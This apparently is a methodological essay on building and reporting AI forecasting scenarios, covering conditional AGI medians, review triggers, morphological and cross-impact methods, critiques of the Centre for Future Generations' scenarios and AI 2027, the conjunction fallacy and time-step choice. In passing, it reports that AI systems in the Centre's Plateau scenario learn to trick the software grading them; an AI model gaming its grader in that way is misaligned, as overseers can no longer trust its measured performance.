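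Critics of these trends should also report the period their data covers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI does in real work. He calculates that at an 80% success rate, AI systems handle tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with hours on METR's tasks. This is a strong objection to reading "a working month" as a month of somebody's actual job. His further claim, that real-world progress is much slower than forecast, relies partly on OpenAI's figures from June to October, a short period for judging a trend.

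A claim of acceleration depends on two time periods, because it compares recent growth with earlier growth. METR compared the year after October 2025 with a baseline that began in March 2024 and found that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to normal. A scenario that projects the higher speed forward should therefore state which baseline it used.

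### Caps such as "before 2100"

Some forecasts give a median year only for the cases in which the event happens before a certain date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports such a median. Its expert panel gave a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For the cases in which that happens, the panel's median year was 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

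"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a natural headline, and it would be wrong. Consider a single forecaster who holds both numbers. Her chance of agreed AGI by 2050 is

$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$

Since 40% is less than half, her unconditional median is later than 2050. It is the year when her conditional probability reaches $0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5\%$, which depends on how she distributes the half that falls after 2050. If she spread that half evenly up to 2100, her unconditional median would be about 2063.

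Forecasters therefore have to report the two numbers together. Another forecaster could also have a conditional median of 2050 while thinking AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving this century. Her chance by 2050 would be 5%, and she would have no unconditional median before 2100.

For a panel, even the multiplication isn't strictly valid. The person with the median probability may not be the person with the median year, and the result depends on how individuals combine the two. In this invented example, both three-member panels have a median chance of 80% before 2100 and a median conditional chance of 50% by 2050:

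| Member | Chance before 2100 | Panel A: chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Panel A: overall chance by 2050 | Panel B: chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Panel B: overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 18% | 50% | 45% |
| Second | 80% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Third | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| **Panel median** | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** | **50%** | **45%** |

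Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the median of the members' overall chances is 30% in the first and 45% in the second. A scenario author who uses the Forecasting Research Institute's figures can say they suggest a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, if the text marks this as an approximation. Panel organisers can avoid the problem by calculating each member's overall chance before taking the median.

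### When to review a scenario

AI forecasts can go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that her month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. The 2019–2025 trend had implied a task horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, and the model's task horizon was about 12 hours even after the March correction.

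Forecasters can also reverse direction. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind such warnings. An intelligence explosion is a different event from AGI, and Kokotajlo's remark doesn't specify a mode or a median, so it doesn't show how far his forecast moved. But anyone still planning with the January figures would want to know about it, and an annual review due in January 2027 would have come two months after it was published.

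A scenario therefore needs a review date and a trigger for an earlier review. The speed of its main input is a reasonable guide to the date. At a doubling time of 129 days, the task horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 in six months and 7 in a year, so a scenario that depends on it is due for review after six months. One about licensing law could probably wait longer. The trigger should be specific enough for an outsider to notice. For instance:

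> We will review this scenario by 10 June 2027. We will review it within a month if METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 falls below 100 days or rises above 160. If no review has appeared by 10 December 2027, readers should treat the scenario's dates as expired.

The last sentence protects readers when a project loses its funding or its authors lose interest. Poleg's dashboard uses a simpler method for a chart, giving the month of the latest observation and how often to expect a new one, so readers can tell whether an update is overdue.

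The authors should publish the outcome of each review, even if they changed nothing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated log that could serve as an example. It records each batch of new measurements, the correction of 3 March and the warning of 8 May that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The page also lists recent models that METR hasn't measured.

Authors who review their forecasts often may revise them in response to noise, especially if they use a short look-back window, and critics may suspect them of replacing a forecast whenever it begins to look wrong. To address this, authors should keep every version online with its original dates and score all of them. An expired scenario should no longer guide planning, but it still belongs in its authors' track record.

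## Reporting how storylines were built and chosen

Scenario authors usually consider more stories than they publish. Readers see only the published ones, so they can't tell whether a missing story was impossible, unlikely, dull or never thought of. To show them, an author has to report the candidate stories, the rules for discarding them, which ones were discarded and who decided. The details to report depend on the method, and four methods are common.

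### Two-axis grids

To build a two-axis grid, a team lists the forces that could shape the future, such as the speed of AI progress, energy prices or public opinion. It then picks the two that seem most important and hardest to predict, draws them as crossing axes, and writes one story for each of the four quadrants.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios using two such axes. One separates fast growth in capabilities, driven by automated AI research, from gradual progress that levels off. The other separates a world with one dominant AI developer from one with several competitors. The grid helps readers locate the scenarios, but the Centre didn't build them from it, and five scenarios can't fit one to a quadrant.

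The quadrants of a grid look equally likely even when the author doesn't think they are. Suppose an author gives fast progress a 30% chance and thinks one developer would dominate with 80% probability if progress is fast and 40% if it is gradual. Fast progress with several competitors then has a 6% chance, and gradual progress with several competitors has a 42% chance. The gradual scenario is seven times as likely, but each gets one story of about the same length. Authors should say whether one axis affects the other. They should also name the force that ranked third, since a slightly different vote would have produced four different stories.

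### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The team lists its parameters, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination and discards the ones that don't hold together. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values:

$v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_N$

Nine parameters with four values each give 262,144 combinations, far too many to judge one by one. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains the usual shortcut, which is to judge pairs of values and discard every combination that contains two values that can't coexist. This leaves only 576 pairs to judge.

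Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for excluding a pair. A formal contradiction follows from the meaning of the words. For example, a country can't build bomb shelters only in its largest cities and also give everybody the same quality of shelter. An empirical exclusion depends on knowledge about the world, such as the fact that nobody can yet prevent earthquakes. A normative exclusion rules out what the team considers unwise or wrong, such as buying rescue services expensive equipment without training anyone to use it.

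He warns against passing off value judgements as evidence, or the reverse. He also wants the team to have an outside facilitator with no stake in the subject, and to record its reasons during the session because people soon forget them. The record should cover the pairs the team allowed as well as those it excluded, since a critic may find an allowed pair absurd.

### Cross-impact balance

In morphological analysis, the team judges whether two developments can coexist, while in cross-impact balance it scores how strongly each development favours or hinders the others. The scores can come from experts, stakeholders or published literature, according to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the website of the Stuttgart research group that developed the method. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* adds the analysts' own experience as a source.

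Here is a small invented example with scores from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). The opposite outcome always gets the opposite score.

| If this is the case | AI research is automated | US–China rivalry escalates | A treaty limits AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research is automated | – | +2 | +1 |
| AI research isn't automated | – | −2 | −1 |
| Rivalry escalates | +2 | – | −2 |
| Rivalry doesn't escalate | +1 | – | +2 |
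| A treaty limits AI | −3 | −3 | – |
| There is no treaty | +1 | +1 | – |

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores in each column. Suppose a combination has automated research, no escalation and no treaty. In the rivalry column, automated research contributes +2 and the lack of a treaty +1. The total of +3 means that rivalry should escalate, but the combination assumes it doesn't, so it fails the test.

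Two of the eight combinations pass. One is a race, with automated research, escalating rivalry and no treaty. The other has a treaty but no automated research or escalating rivalry. With more developments to combine, the share that passes can be much smaller. In the tutorial *CIB Analysis*, only 10 of the 486 combinations for an imaginary country pass, or about 2%.

Small disagreements about the scores can change which scenarios remain. If an expert thinks that calm relations have no effect on the chance of a treaty, the +2 in the last column becomes 0. The treaty world then fails, and only the race remains. Authors who use this method should therefore publish the whole matrix, say who supplied the scores, and report which score changes would add or remove a scenario.

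AI forecasting scenarios should also list some of the combinations that failed. A combination passes if its parts support each other, which doesn't make it likely, and one that fails may still describe a transitional stage. For example, a world with automated research but no rivalry or treaty might last for a year, during which diplomacy could still succeed.

### Writing in sequence

Other authors write the first few months, ask what would follow, and write the next period, repeating this until the end. They can test the story in a tabletop exercise, in which players take roles such as a government or an AI company and respond to each other's moves. The players may do things the authors hadn't thought of.

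This method suits stories in which each event depends on the last. But it doesn't produce a list of candidate storylines, because the author discards the alternatives with each choice of what happens next. The author therefore has to record the main forks and abandoned drafts while writing.

The table sets out what to report for each method.

| Method | Candidates | Discards | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
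| Two-axis grid | Every force considered, with its rank | The forces ranked just below the top two | Who ranked the forces, and whether the axes affect each other |
| Morphological analysis | Parameters, values and definitions | Every excluded pair, with the type of reason | Who judged the pairs, and how the remaining combinations became stories |
| Cross-impact balance | Developments, outcomes and the full matrix | Combinations that narrowly failed | Who supplied the scores, and which ones change the surviving set |
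| Sequential writing | The main forks in the story | Abandoned drafts and endings | Who had the final say, and what exercises and reviewers changed |

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* and published an unusually full account of it. The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025, which is also the cut-off date for the content. The team began with 25 parameters that could change important policy decisions and cut them to nine. For example, it dropped public backlash against AI because this would matter mainly through its effects on other parameters, and it dropped job losses because they follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes.

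Each remaining parameter is a yes-or-no question with a written definition. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast. Nine such questions have $2^9 = 512$ possible sets of answers. The Centre then published four exclusions:

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to align AI systems that humans can no longer supervise | Alignment matters less if AI never becomes very capable |
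| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a treaty | The two leads contradict each other |
| Powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) and insufficient guardrails | Scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy |
| Escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research | AI wouldn't become a national security priority |

Grouping the parameters that appear together in exclusions makes the remaining combinations easier to count. Five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry remain. So do seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the treaty, and three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. The ninth parameter, economically useful AI agents, appears in no exclusion, so both its values remain.

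$5 \times 7 \times 3 \times 2 = 210$

This leaves 41% of the 512 combinations. Ritchey says the usual share is 1–10%, or 5 to 51 combinations here, but that scenarios of the distant future often keep more because it is hard to rule anything out. The Centre doesn't say whether it made further exclusions, and its methodology page lists no others.

Most of the reduction seems to have come in the next step, when the team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical stories. This grouping cut the number of possibilities by a factor of about 21, compared with 2.4 for the four exclusions. The team asked whether each variation would change what the story meant for policymakers, and picked the clusters it considered essential. The Centre explains this reasoning only in general terms and does not list which combinations went into which story. It is also unclear whether ten was a result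 or a limit, because the Centre first says that it had no fixed number in mind but expected about ten, and later that it aimed for a maximum of ten.

Feedback from outside experts then changed some of the stories. In the Arms Race scenario, the team had assumed that competition between states would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers thought a long, stable rivalry was also possible, so the team wrote an ending for each. Open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek prompted a new ending for the Take-off scenario. At least these changes didn't come from the nine parameters, and the Centre deserves credit for reporting them, because readers can see what the feedback did. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

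### Checking the Centre's record

Because the Centre published its definitions and exclusions together, readers can check them against each other. They will find at least one problem besides the conflicting definitions of a "narrow" US lead mentioned earlier.

The third exclusion is the clearest case. The Centre's written description rules out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, but the coded pair rules out futures that combine powerful open-weight models with insufficient guardrails, where one would expect misuse. Taken literally, the code removes the futures that the Centre wanted to keep, probably including one it published, Decentralised Mayhem, in which a research collective strips the guardrails from an open-weight model and hackers use the result. The definition of the guardrail parameter adds to the problem because it covers guardrails in closed models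 and biological design tools, not in open-weight models.

The team evidently followed the words, so the error is probably only in the write-up. Correcting the pair leaves the count at 210 but changes 70 of the combinations, so anyone who rebuilt the set from the published codes would get 70 wrong combinations even though the total matched.

The Centre excluded futures in which the most powerful open-weight models don't lead to misuse. It states that it did so "not because it is unlikely" that they will happen, but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. This exclusion removed a quarter of the 280 combinations that would otherwise remain. One published ending, A Bright Winter, does include harmless open-weight models, but only older or smaller ones. A minister deciding whether to restrict the most powerful open-weight models can therefore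 use the set to prepare for misuse, but not to judge how often such models would lead to it.

Ritchey's three types of exclusion cover contradictions, empirical judgements and judgements about what people ought to do. Exclusion for lack of relevance doesn't clearly fit any of them, so authors should give it its own label, such as "possible, but left out to keep the set useful".

The first exclusion has a similar fault. If alignment matters less in a world without automated research, it would make sense to ignore the alignment parameter there. The exclusion instead deletes such worlds when alignment is unsolved, leaving only those where it is solved. The published Plateau scenario doesn't fit this, because its AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them and nobody finds a reliable way to align more capable ones. The team may have considered the solved and unsolved versions nearly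 identical and kept one arbitrarily, but the code doesn't show that.

Readers could reasonably disagree with the fourth exclusion. In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, when AI has made algorithmic progress at the leading American company only 50% faster, well short of the Centre's threefold threshold. If one government can move that early, both might, since governments can act on what they expect AI to do. A yes-or-no parameter also has no date, so it can't show which development came first.

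The Centre mentions 25 initial parameters and a full list of 20 experts but names only 22 parameters and 18 people, so readers can't check who the other two experts are or judge the omission of the other three parameters. Two of the named experts, Kokotajlo and Lifland, wrote *AI 2027*, and the Centre used that project's forecast of computing power as one of its upper bounds, so agreement between the two projects shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

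### How AI 2027 got its two endings

*AI 2027* was written in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until the scenario reached an ending. The team then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

Some of the forecasts published with the story shaped it, and others came later. Lifland told AXRP that the team did much of the work on computing power early and used the figures in the scenario. The team also wrote out several hypotheses about the AI systems' goals and used the one it found most likely. By the time it forecast when AI would automate coding and how fast AI would improve afterwards, changing the story's pace would have been a lot of work, so it made few changes. These later forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland described them as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Authors should say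 whether the story or the model came first, because a reader who finds a detailed model next to a story could easily assume that the model produced it.

The tabletop exercises are harder to assess. The AI Futures Project describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that starts in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen it. The team started there because it was the last moment in the story that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. The game can therefore suggest what governments and companies might do next, but it can't test whether such an AI will exist by then or whether China will steal it.

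Most games ended with the development of superintelligence, and all of them included cyberattacks. China "sometimes" invaded Taiwan, and the games escalated into a world war "in a few cases", but the project gives no counts for either. About 25 games informed the scenario according to the project's home page, while the page about the team gives the number as "more than a dozen" and mentions over 30 in total. These figures may date from different months. A short table of games, players and outcomes would settle the number and show whether the published story resembles a typical game or a rare one. The frequencies would still only describe how these players behaved under these rules, not the probabilities of real events.

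Over 100 people gave feedback, and the project names many of them, including sceptics such as Gary Marcus. Unlike the Centre, it gives no examples on those pages of what the feedback changed.

The team finished the race ending first. It says it then wrote the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome that started from roughly the same premises. In the AXRP interview, Lifland adds that the team spent a while trying to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. It couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause required geopolitical conditions that the team found hard to believe. Even in the published slowdown ending, the company never becomes very confident that its AI is safe.

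This failed attempt is one of the project's more interesting results, but a reader who sees only the two finished endings wouldn't know that the team looked for a robust route to safety and didn't find one it believed. *Thoughts on AI 2027* considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Lifland wouldn't go that far, but he agreed that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown than it should. The team could have told readers in a note at the fork that it had tried a safer version and given it up.

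### Why a set isn't a probability distribution

A reader who has to choose between two endings on a web page may assume that each has about a 50% chance, though Lifland thought the race ending was more likely. By the same reasoning, a reader would give each of the Centre's ten endings a 10% chance. Weimer-Jehle (2021), in *Qualitative prospektive Methoden*, quotes Michael Porter's definition of a scenario as "not a forecast, but one possible future outcome". Readers can't learn from a definition like this how much weight to give each outcome, so they may assume that all are equally likely.

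Experiments on probability judgement suggest why. When people divide probability among a list of options, they tend towards equal shares, so splitting one option in two raises the total probability they give it. Psychologists call this partition dependence. The classic experiments used lists of events, not AI scenarios, so they make the mistake plausible here but don't show how common it is.

Counting combinations can be badly misleading, as the Centre's 210 show. AI research was automated in half of the original 512 combinations, but it is automated in 168 (80%) of the 210 left after the exclusions, because two of the exclusions remove only combinations without it. A binding treaty appears in 120 of the 210 (57%) because another exclusion removes only combinations without one. These percentages result from the team's decisions about which combinations to drop and are not evidence about the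 future.

Readers can also misunderstand the middle scenario. If a set runs from slow to fast, the middle looks like a sensible compromise, and a planner with time for only one scenario will probably pick it. The Centre's yearly growth factors for computing power, for example, start at 2.5 in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off, so the middle value is 3.25. If the Centre had published the two endings of Plateau as separate scenarios, the middle of the six would have fallen between 3 and 3.25, although nothing about AI would have changed. An even number of scenarios removes the single middle one, but readers can still work out where the middle of the set is.

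The way scenarios are selected can also affect a report's conclusions. The Centre decided against giving its scenarios likelihoods so that policymakers would think about each possibility. However, one of the key takeaways it published with them is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The Centre argues that even existing AI can transform work and culture once enough people use it. That may be right, but it needs evidence from outside the set. The absence of a non-disruptive scenario can't support the claim, because the Centre chose the scenarios partly to be diverse and thought-provoking.

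Authors who don't want to give probabilities can still tell readers what all their scenarios have in common and why. Both endings of *AI 2027*, for example, include a rapid intelligence explosion. A government that wants to know what to do if AI progress stalls would learn little from comparing them and would do better to start with the Centre's Plateau scenario.

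## Reporting the level of detail

An author can tell the same storyline in a paragraph or in fifty pages. The level of detail affects how likely the story is, how convincing it sounds and sometimes what it concludes. Level of detail has at least five dimensions. The table illustrates these with the invented coding story, in which a fault in unreviewed AI code takes down a payment network and insurers start to demand a human signature on every change.

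| Dimension | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | By 2030 | In the winter of 2028–29 |
| Places | Worldwide | One country whose insurers demand signatures and one whose insurers don't |
| Named actors | AI companies | A leading company, a foreign rival and the insurers |
| Quantities | A serious outage | An outage of two days |
| Causal mechanisms | Competition speeds up automation | The leading company drops signatures because the rival has pulled ahead |

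A story can be more detailed in some dimensions than in others. *AI 2027* gives figures for computing power but calls the leading company "OpenBrain" rather than predicting which real company will lead. Authors should therefore report the level of detail separately for each dimension.

### Why detail makes a story less likely but more convincing

Each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. For any two events A and B,

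$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance of B if A happens. That factor can't exceed 1, so A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the events are independent.

Suppose a story contains ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right, and none affects the others. The chance that all ten are right is

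$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$

The author can be fairly confident of every sentence and should still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

In most stories the details affect each other, and the true figure can then be far from 11%. Suppose each detail still has an 80% chance overall, but 95% if the previous detail came true and 20% if it didn't. The chance that all ten come true is then $0.8 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.50$. The upper limit is 80%, reached when the details either all happen or all fail to happen. If the details make each other less likely, the chance can be below 11% or even zero. An author who multiplies probabilities therefore has to say whether each one is the detail's overall chance or its chance given the earlier details. If 80% is the chance of each detail given that all the earlier ones have happened, the answer is 11% however closely the details are connected.

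Extra detail can nevertheless make a story seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

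The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the diplomatic break. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. 23% of the students ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. When the killing came with a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes killings for any other reason. Scenario authors have good reasons to add causes and motives, but these are the details most likely to make readers overestimate a scenario's probability.

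The best-known experiment describes Linda, a fictional former philosophy student who cares about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be "a bank teller and an active feminist" than "a bank teller". The students might have taken "a bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to that option, but 57% of a new group still thought the feminist bank teller was more likely. As the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the Istanbul experiment avoids this ambiguity because each forecaster saw only one version.

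These percentages don't show how common the error is, because the two psychologists designed their problems to produce it. They also tested short statements, not long scenarios. Writing scenarios may also distort the author's own judgement. The blog post *Mind Wide Open* describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine different futures for Canada. The experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise and to an average of 158% afterwards.

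### What detail is good for

An author can avoid the conjunction problem by staying vague, but the forecast becomes less useful. "AI will change software work" is almost certain to come true, but it is too general to plan around. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They suggest weighing how informative a statement would be if true against how likely it is to be true.

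Writing in detail also makes authors notice their assumptions. Suppose a coarse scenario says that governments respond to a major AI accident with regulation. To tell this month by month, the author has to decide which legislature acts, when the law passes and when it takes effect. She may find that an accident in January 2029 leads to a law that applies from mid-2031, a year after the last programmer in her scenario stops writing code. The coarse version relied on an unstated assumption that legislation moves faster than AI. The *AI 2027* team learned something similar when it tried to write a safer ending and couldn't make it believable.

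Readers can find errors only in statements specific enough to be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that a concrete scenario gives other people a starting point, because they can say which parts they think would or wouldn't happen. For example, in *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, and a critic can compare that figure with measurements. A vaguer statement, such as "AI begins to accelerate research", would be hard to check this way because it is consistent with almost any measurement.

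### Why a story of likely months is too calm

Authors who avoid improbable details can make the opposite mistake. In the example Lifland gave AXRP in August 2026, an extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one over 24 months is

$1 - 0.97^{24} \approx 0.52$

If a story has "nothing" as the entry for every month, adding an event in, say, May 2028 seems an obvious remedy, but it creates a different problem:

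| What happens over the 24 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| No extraordinary event | 48% |
| Exactly one, in any month | 36% |
| Exactly one, in May 2028 (included in the row above) | 1.5% |
| Two or more | 16% |

The calm story is the most likely single sequence, and adding an event in May 2028 makes the story 32 times less likely. Yet a government that plans only for the calm story has a slightly more than 50% chance of being unprepared. The author can resolve this by stating separately that she forecasts something extraordinary will probably happen within two years, and that she chose May 2028 as an example.

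Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached by a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A careful plan, for example, succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways. A surprise that could come in any of 24 months is easy to underrate for the same reason.

An author could also choose surprises at random. She would list possible shocks with their monthly probabilities, draw from the list for each month and write the story around the results. She should then publish the list with its probabilities and say whether she redrew any result she disliked.

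The most likely story also depends on the length of the time step. The chance of an extraordinary event in a whole year is 31%, so an author who writes in yearly steps will still enter "nothing" each time. If she treats the two years as a single step, "something" becomes the likelier entry, although her beliefs haven't changed.

### When the time step changes the result

Energy modellers have measured how much the time step can matter. Şener, Kocuk and Yüksel (2025), in *A Dynamic Strategic Plan for Transition to Campus-Scale Clean Electricity*, planned how Middle East Technical University could run entirely on its own renewable electricity by 2040. Their model finds the cheapest 15-year schedule for buying solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. The main version requires supply to cover demand in every two-hour period. They also ran versions that balance supply and demand only over each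 day, week or month, and tested the resulting plans against the two-hour data.

| Time step | Expected cost of the plan (million US dollars) | Share of demand unmet in the two-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 75.8 | None, because the model requires supply to cover demand |
| One day | 61.3 | 22.1% |
| One week | 39.1 | 40.2% |
| One month | 30.7 | 44.0% |

The monthly plan looks cheap because monthly totals combine noon and night. Surplus solar power at midday offsets the evening shortage in those totals, and the same happens in weekly totals, so neither plan includes batteries. Buying the missing electricity from the grid would cost another 29.6 million dollars under the monthly plan, almost as much as the plan itself.

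A larger model shows the same effect. Schyska, Kies and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Power System Expansion Models*, varied the detail of a model of Europe's power system. Batteries disappeared from the results when the time step was longer than six hours. When the step went from three hours to a day, investment in offshore wind fell from about €23 billion to zero, while investment in solar rose from about €40 billion to more than €60 billion. Changing the number of places in the model had much less effect.

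Spatial detail can still matter for some questions. In *Quantifying the relative importance of the spatial and temporal resolution*, Moksnes and Usher (2023) modelled electricity supply in Kenya and Benin. The time step had more influence overall, but spatial detail significantly affected the expansion of power lines to people without electricity.

Finer time steps don't always change the results much, either. In *A graph-based formulation for modeling macro-energy systems* (2020), modelling heat every hour instead of every four hours raised the system's cost only from €397.4 billion to €399.6 billion. A coarse model can also get one result right and another wrong. In *Assessing Modeling Fidelity for Long-Term Battery Energy Storage Planning*, Butt and Li (2026) simulated a battery system over 20 years. A version with 12 representative days a year showed battery replacements at the right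 times but no unmet demand, whereas the full hourly simulation showed 24 megawatt-hours of unmet demand.

These figures don't apply to AI scenarios, which rarely balance quantities hour by hour. But a long time step can hide a short gap in a story as well as in a model. In *AI 2027*, a committee has to decide whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind. If the story were told year by year, both countries could reach the same capabilities in the same year, and the committee's dilemma would disappear. Yearly steps would probably be fine for estimating how many programmers will have jobs in 2035.

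Authors who describe only selected years, such as 2028, 2031 and 2035, should also explain why they chose that spacing. According to *Optimising for the long game* (2025), the spacing of such milestone years can distort energy models, especially when they assess plant closures, but it has received much less attention than the time step within a year. An AI scenario that covered only the three years above would miss a licensing law that started in 2032 and ended in 2034.

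### Labelling the details

Authors can keep a story detailed without misleading readers if they mark how seriously to take each detail. A claim is something they expect and are willing to have others score. An illustration stands for a wider class of events, which its label should name. A placeholder fills a gap where the story needs something but the authors have no view. Here is how an author might label the coding story, with invented probabilities:

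| Detail | Label | Note |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company lets AI agents merge code without human review by the end of 2028 | Claim | 60% |
| A fault takes down a payment network | Illustration | Stands for any serious public damage from unreviewed AI code within a year; 50% if the company drops review |
| The outage lasts two days | Placeholder | Any length that alarms insurers would do |
| Insurers demand a human signature on every change | Claim | 40% if there is serious damage |
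| A foreign rival pulls ahead, and the company drops the signatures | Claim | 50% if insurers demand them |

To find the details that the argument depends on, an author can change each one and see what else has to change. Making the outage three days long would leave the rest of the story intact, but without the insurers most of it would no longer work. A detail can still be a claim even if the plot doesn't depend on it. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the computing figures in *AI 2027* without changing much else, but they were still forecasts.

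Only the details the argument depends on need probabilities, which are easier to follow as counts. In 100 possible futures, the company drops human review in 60. Serious damage follows in 30 of those, insurers then demand signatures in 12 of those 30, and the company later abandons the signatures in 6 of those 12. The storyline therefore has about a 6% chance, before the author accounts for its dates. She can still believe that full automation of coding has a 50% chance by the end of 2030, because it can happen in many other ways. If she publishes both numbers, readers won't mistake doubts about the insurers for doubts about automation.

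Counts may also help authors avoid errors when they estimate probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question asked for numbers of men out of 100, and to 11% with both changes. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for stories about AI, but estimating each part first and thinking in counts takes an author little effort.

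The record should also give the reason for the time step, an item that energy checklists already include in their own form. *An Annual Quasi-Static Time-Series Simulation Framework for Enhanced Transmission System Expansion Planning* (2026) offers a good model. It uses five-minute steps to study batteries and electric vehicles, because charging and voltage change quickly, and considers hourly steps sufficient for long-term energy trends. An AI scenario's author can look for the shortest delay or lead on which her conclusion depends and choose a step shorter than that. She might write:

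> We tell the story in quarters until the end of 2030 because our conclusion depends on one company's lead of six to nine months over another. After 2030 we use yearly steps because we have no evidence about the order of events within a year. The countries are real, the companies are invented, and all sums of money are placeholders. We also drafted the story in yearly steps, and in that version the insurers made no difference to the outcome.

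## Defining outcomes so that a scenario can be checked

The coding story now includes a labelled claim that there is a 60% chance the leading company will let AI agents merge code without human review by the end of 2028. In 2029, readers could still disagree about whether this happened, because the company might have humans review one change in fifty, or require a human signature only for code that handles payments.

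### What resolution criteria contain

To prevent such disputes, resolution criteria should name the event, a threshold, a source, a deadline and a treatment of unclear cases. Many scenarios contain a sentence like this one:

> By mid-2030, AI writes almost all the code at the leading AI company.

A checkable version is longer and duller:

> Between 1 April and 30 June 2030, people type or edit fewer than 1% of the lines of code that the AI developer with the highest revenue in 2029 adds to its products. We will judge the claim by the company's own published figure, unless an outside auditor has published a different one. If neither has published a figure by 31 December 2030, we will list the claim as unresolved.

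| Part | In the checkable version | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | People type or edit lines that the company adds to its products | Whether code counts as AI-written if a programmer corrects it afterwards |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1% of lines | Whether "almost all" means 90% or 99.9% |
| Source | The company's figure, or an auditor's | Whether an anonymous employee's estimate is good enough |
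| Deadline | April to June 2030 | Whether "mid-2030" includes September |
| Unclear cases | Unresolved if there is no figure by the end of 2030 | Whether silence counts as a miss |

A rule like this can be met before the outcome the author cares about happens. AI might write 99% of the lines of code while programmers still make every important decision. Kokotajlo's early forecasts have this problem. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that this question could resolve "yes" before AI meets its own definition of AGI, although Kokotajlo had something like that definition in mind when he answered. Authors should publish both the outcome they care about and the rule for checking it, and say whether they expect the rule to be met too early or too late.

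The source can also change while people are forecasting. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's benchmark. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) by 2028. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a much stronger model to its chart. People who answered before and after that date had different evidence, so a rule should give the date or version of its source.

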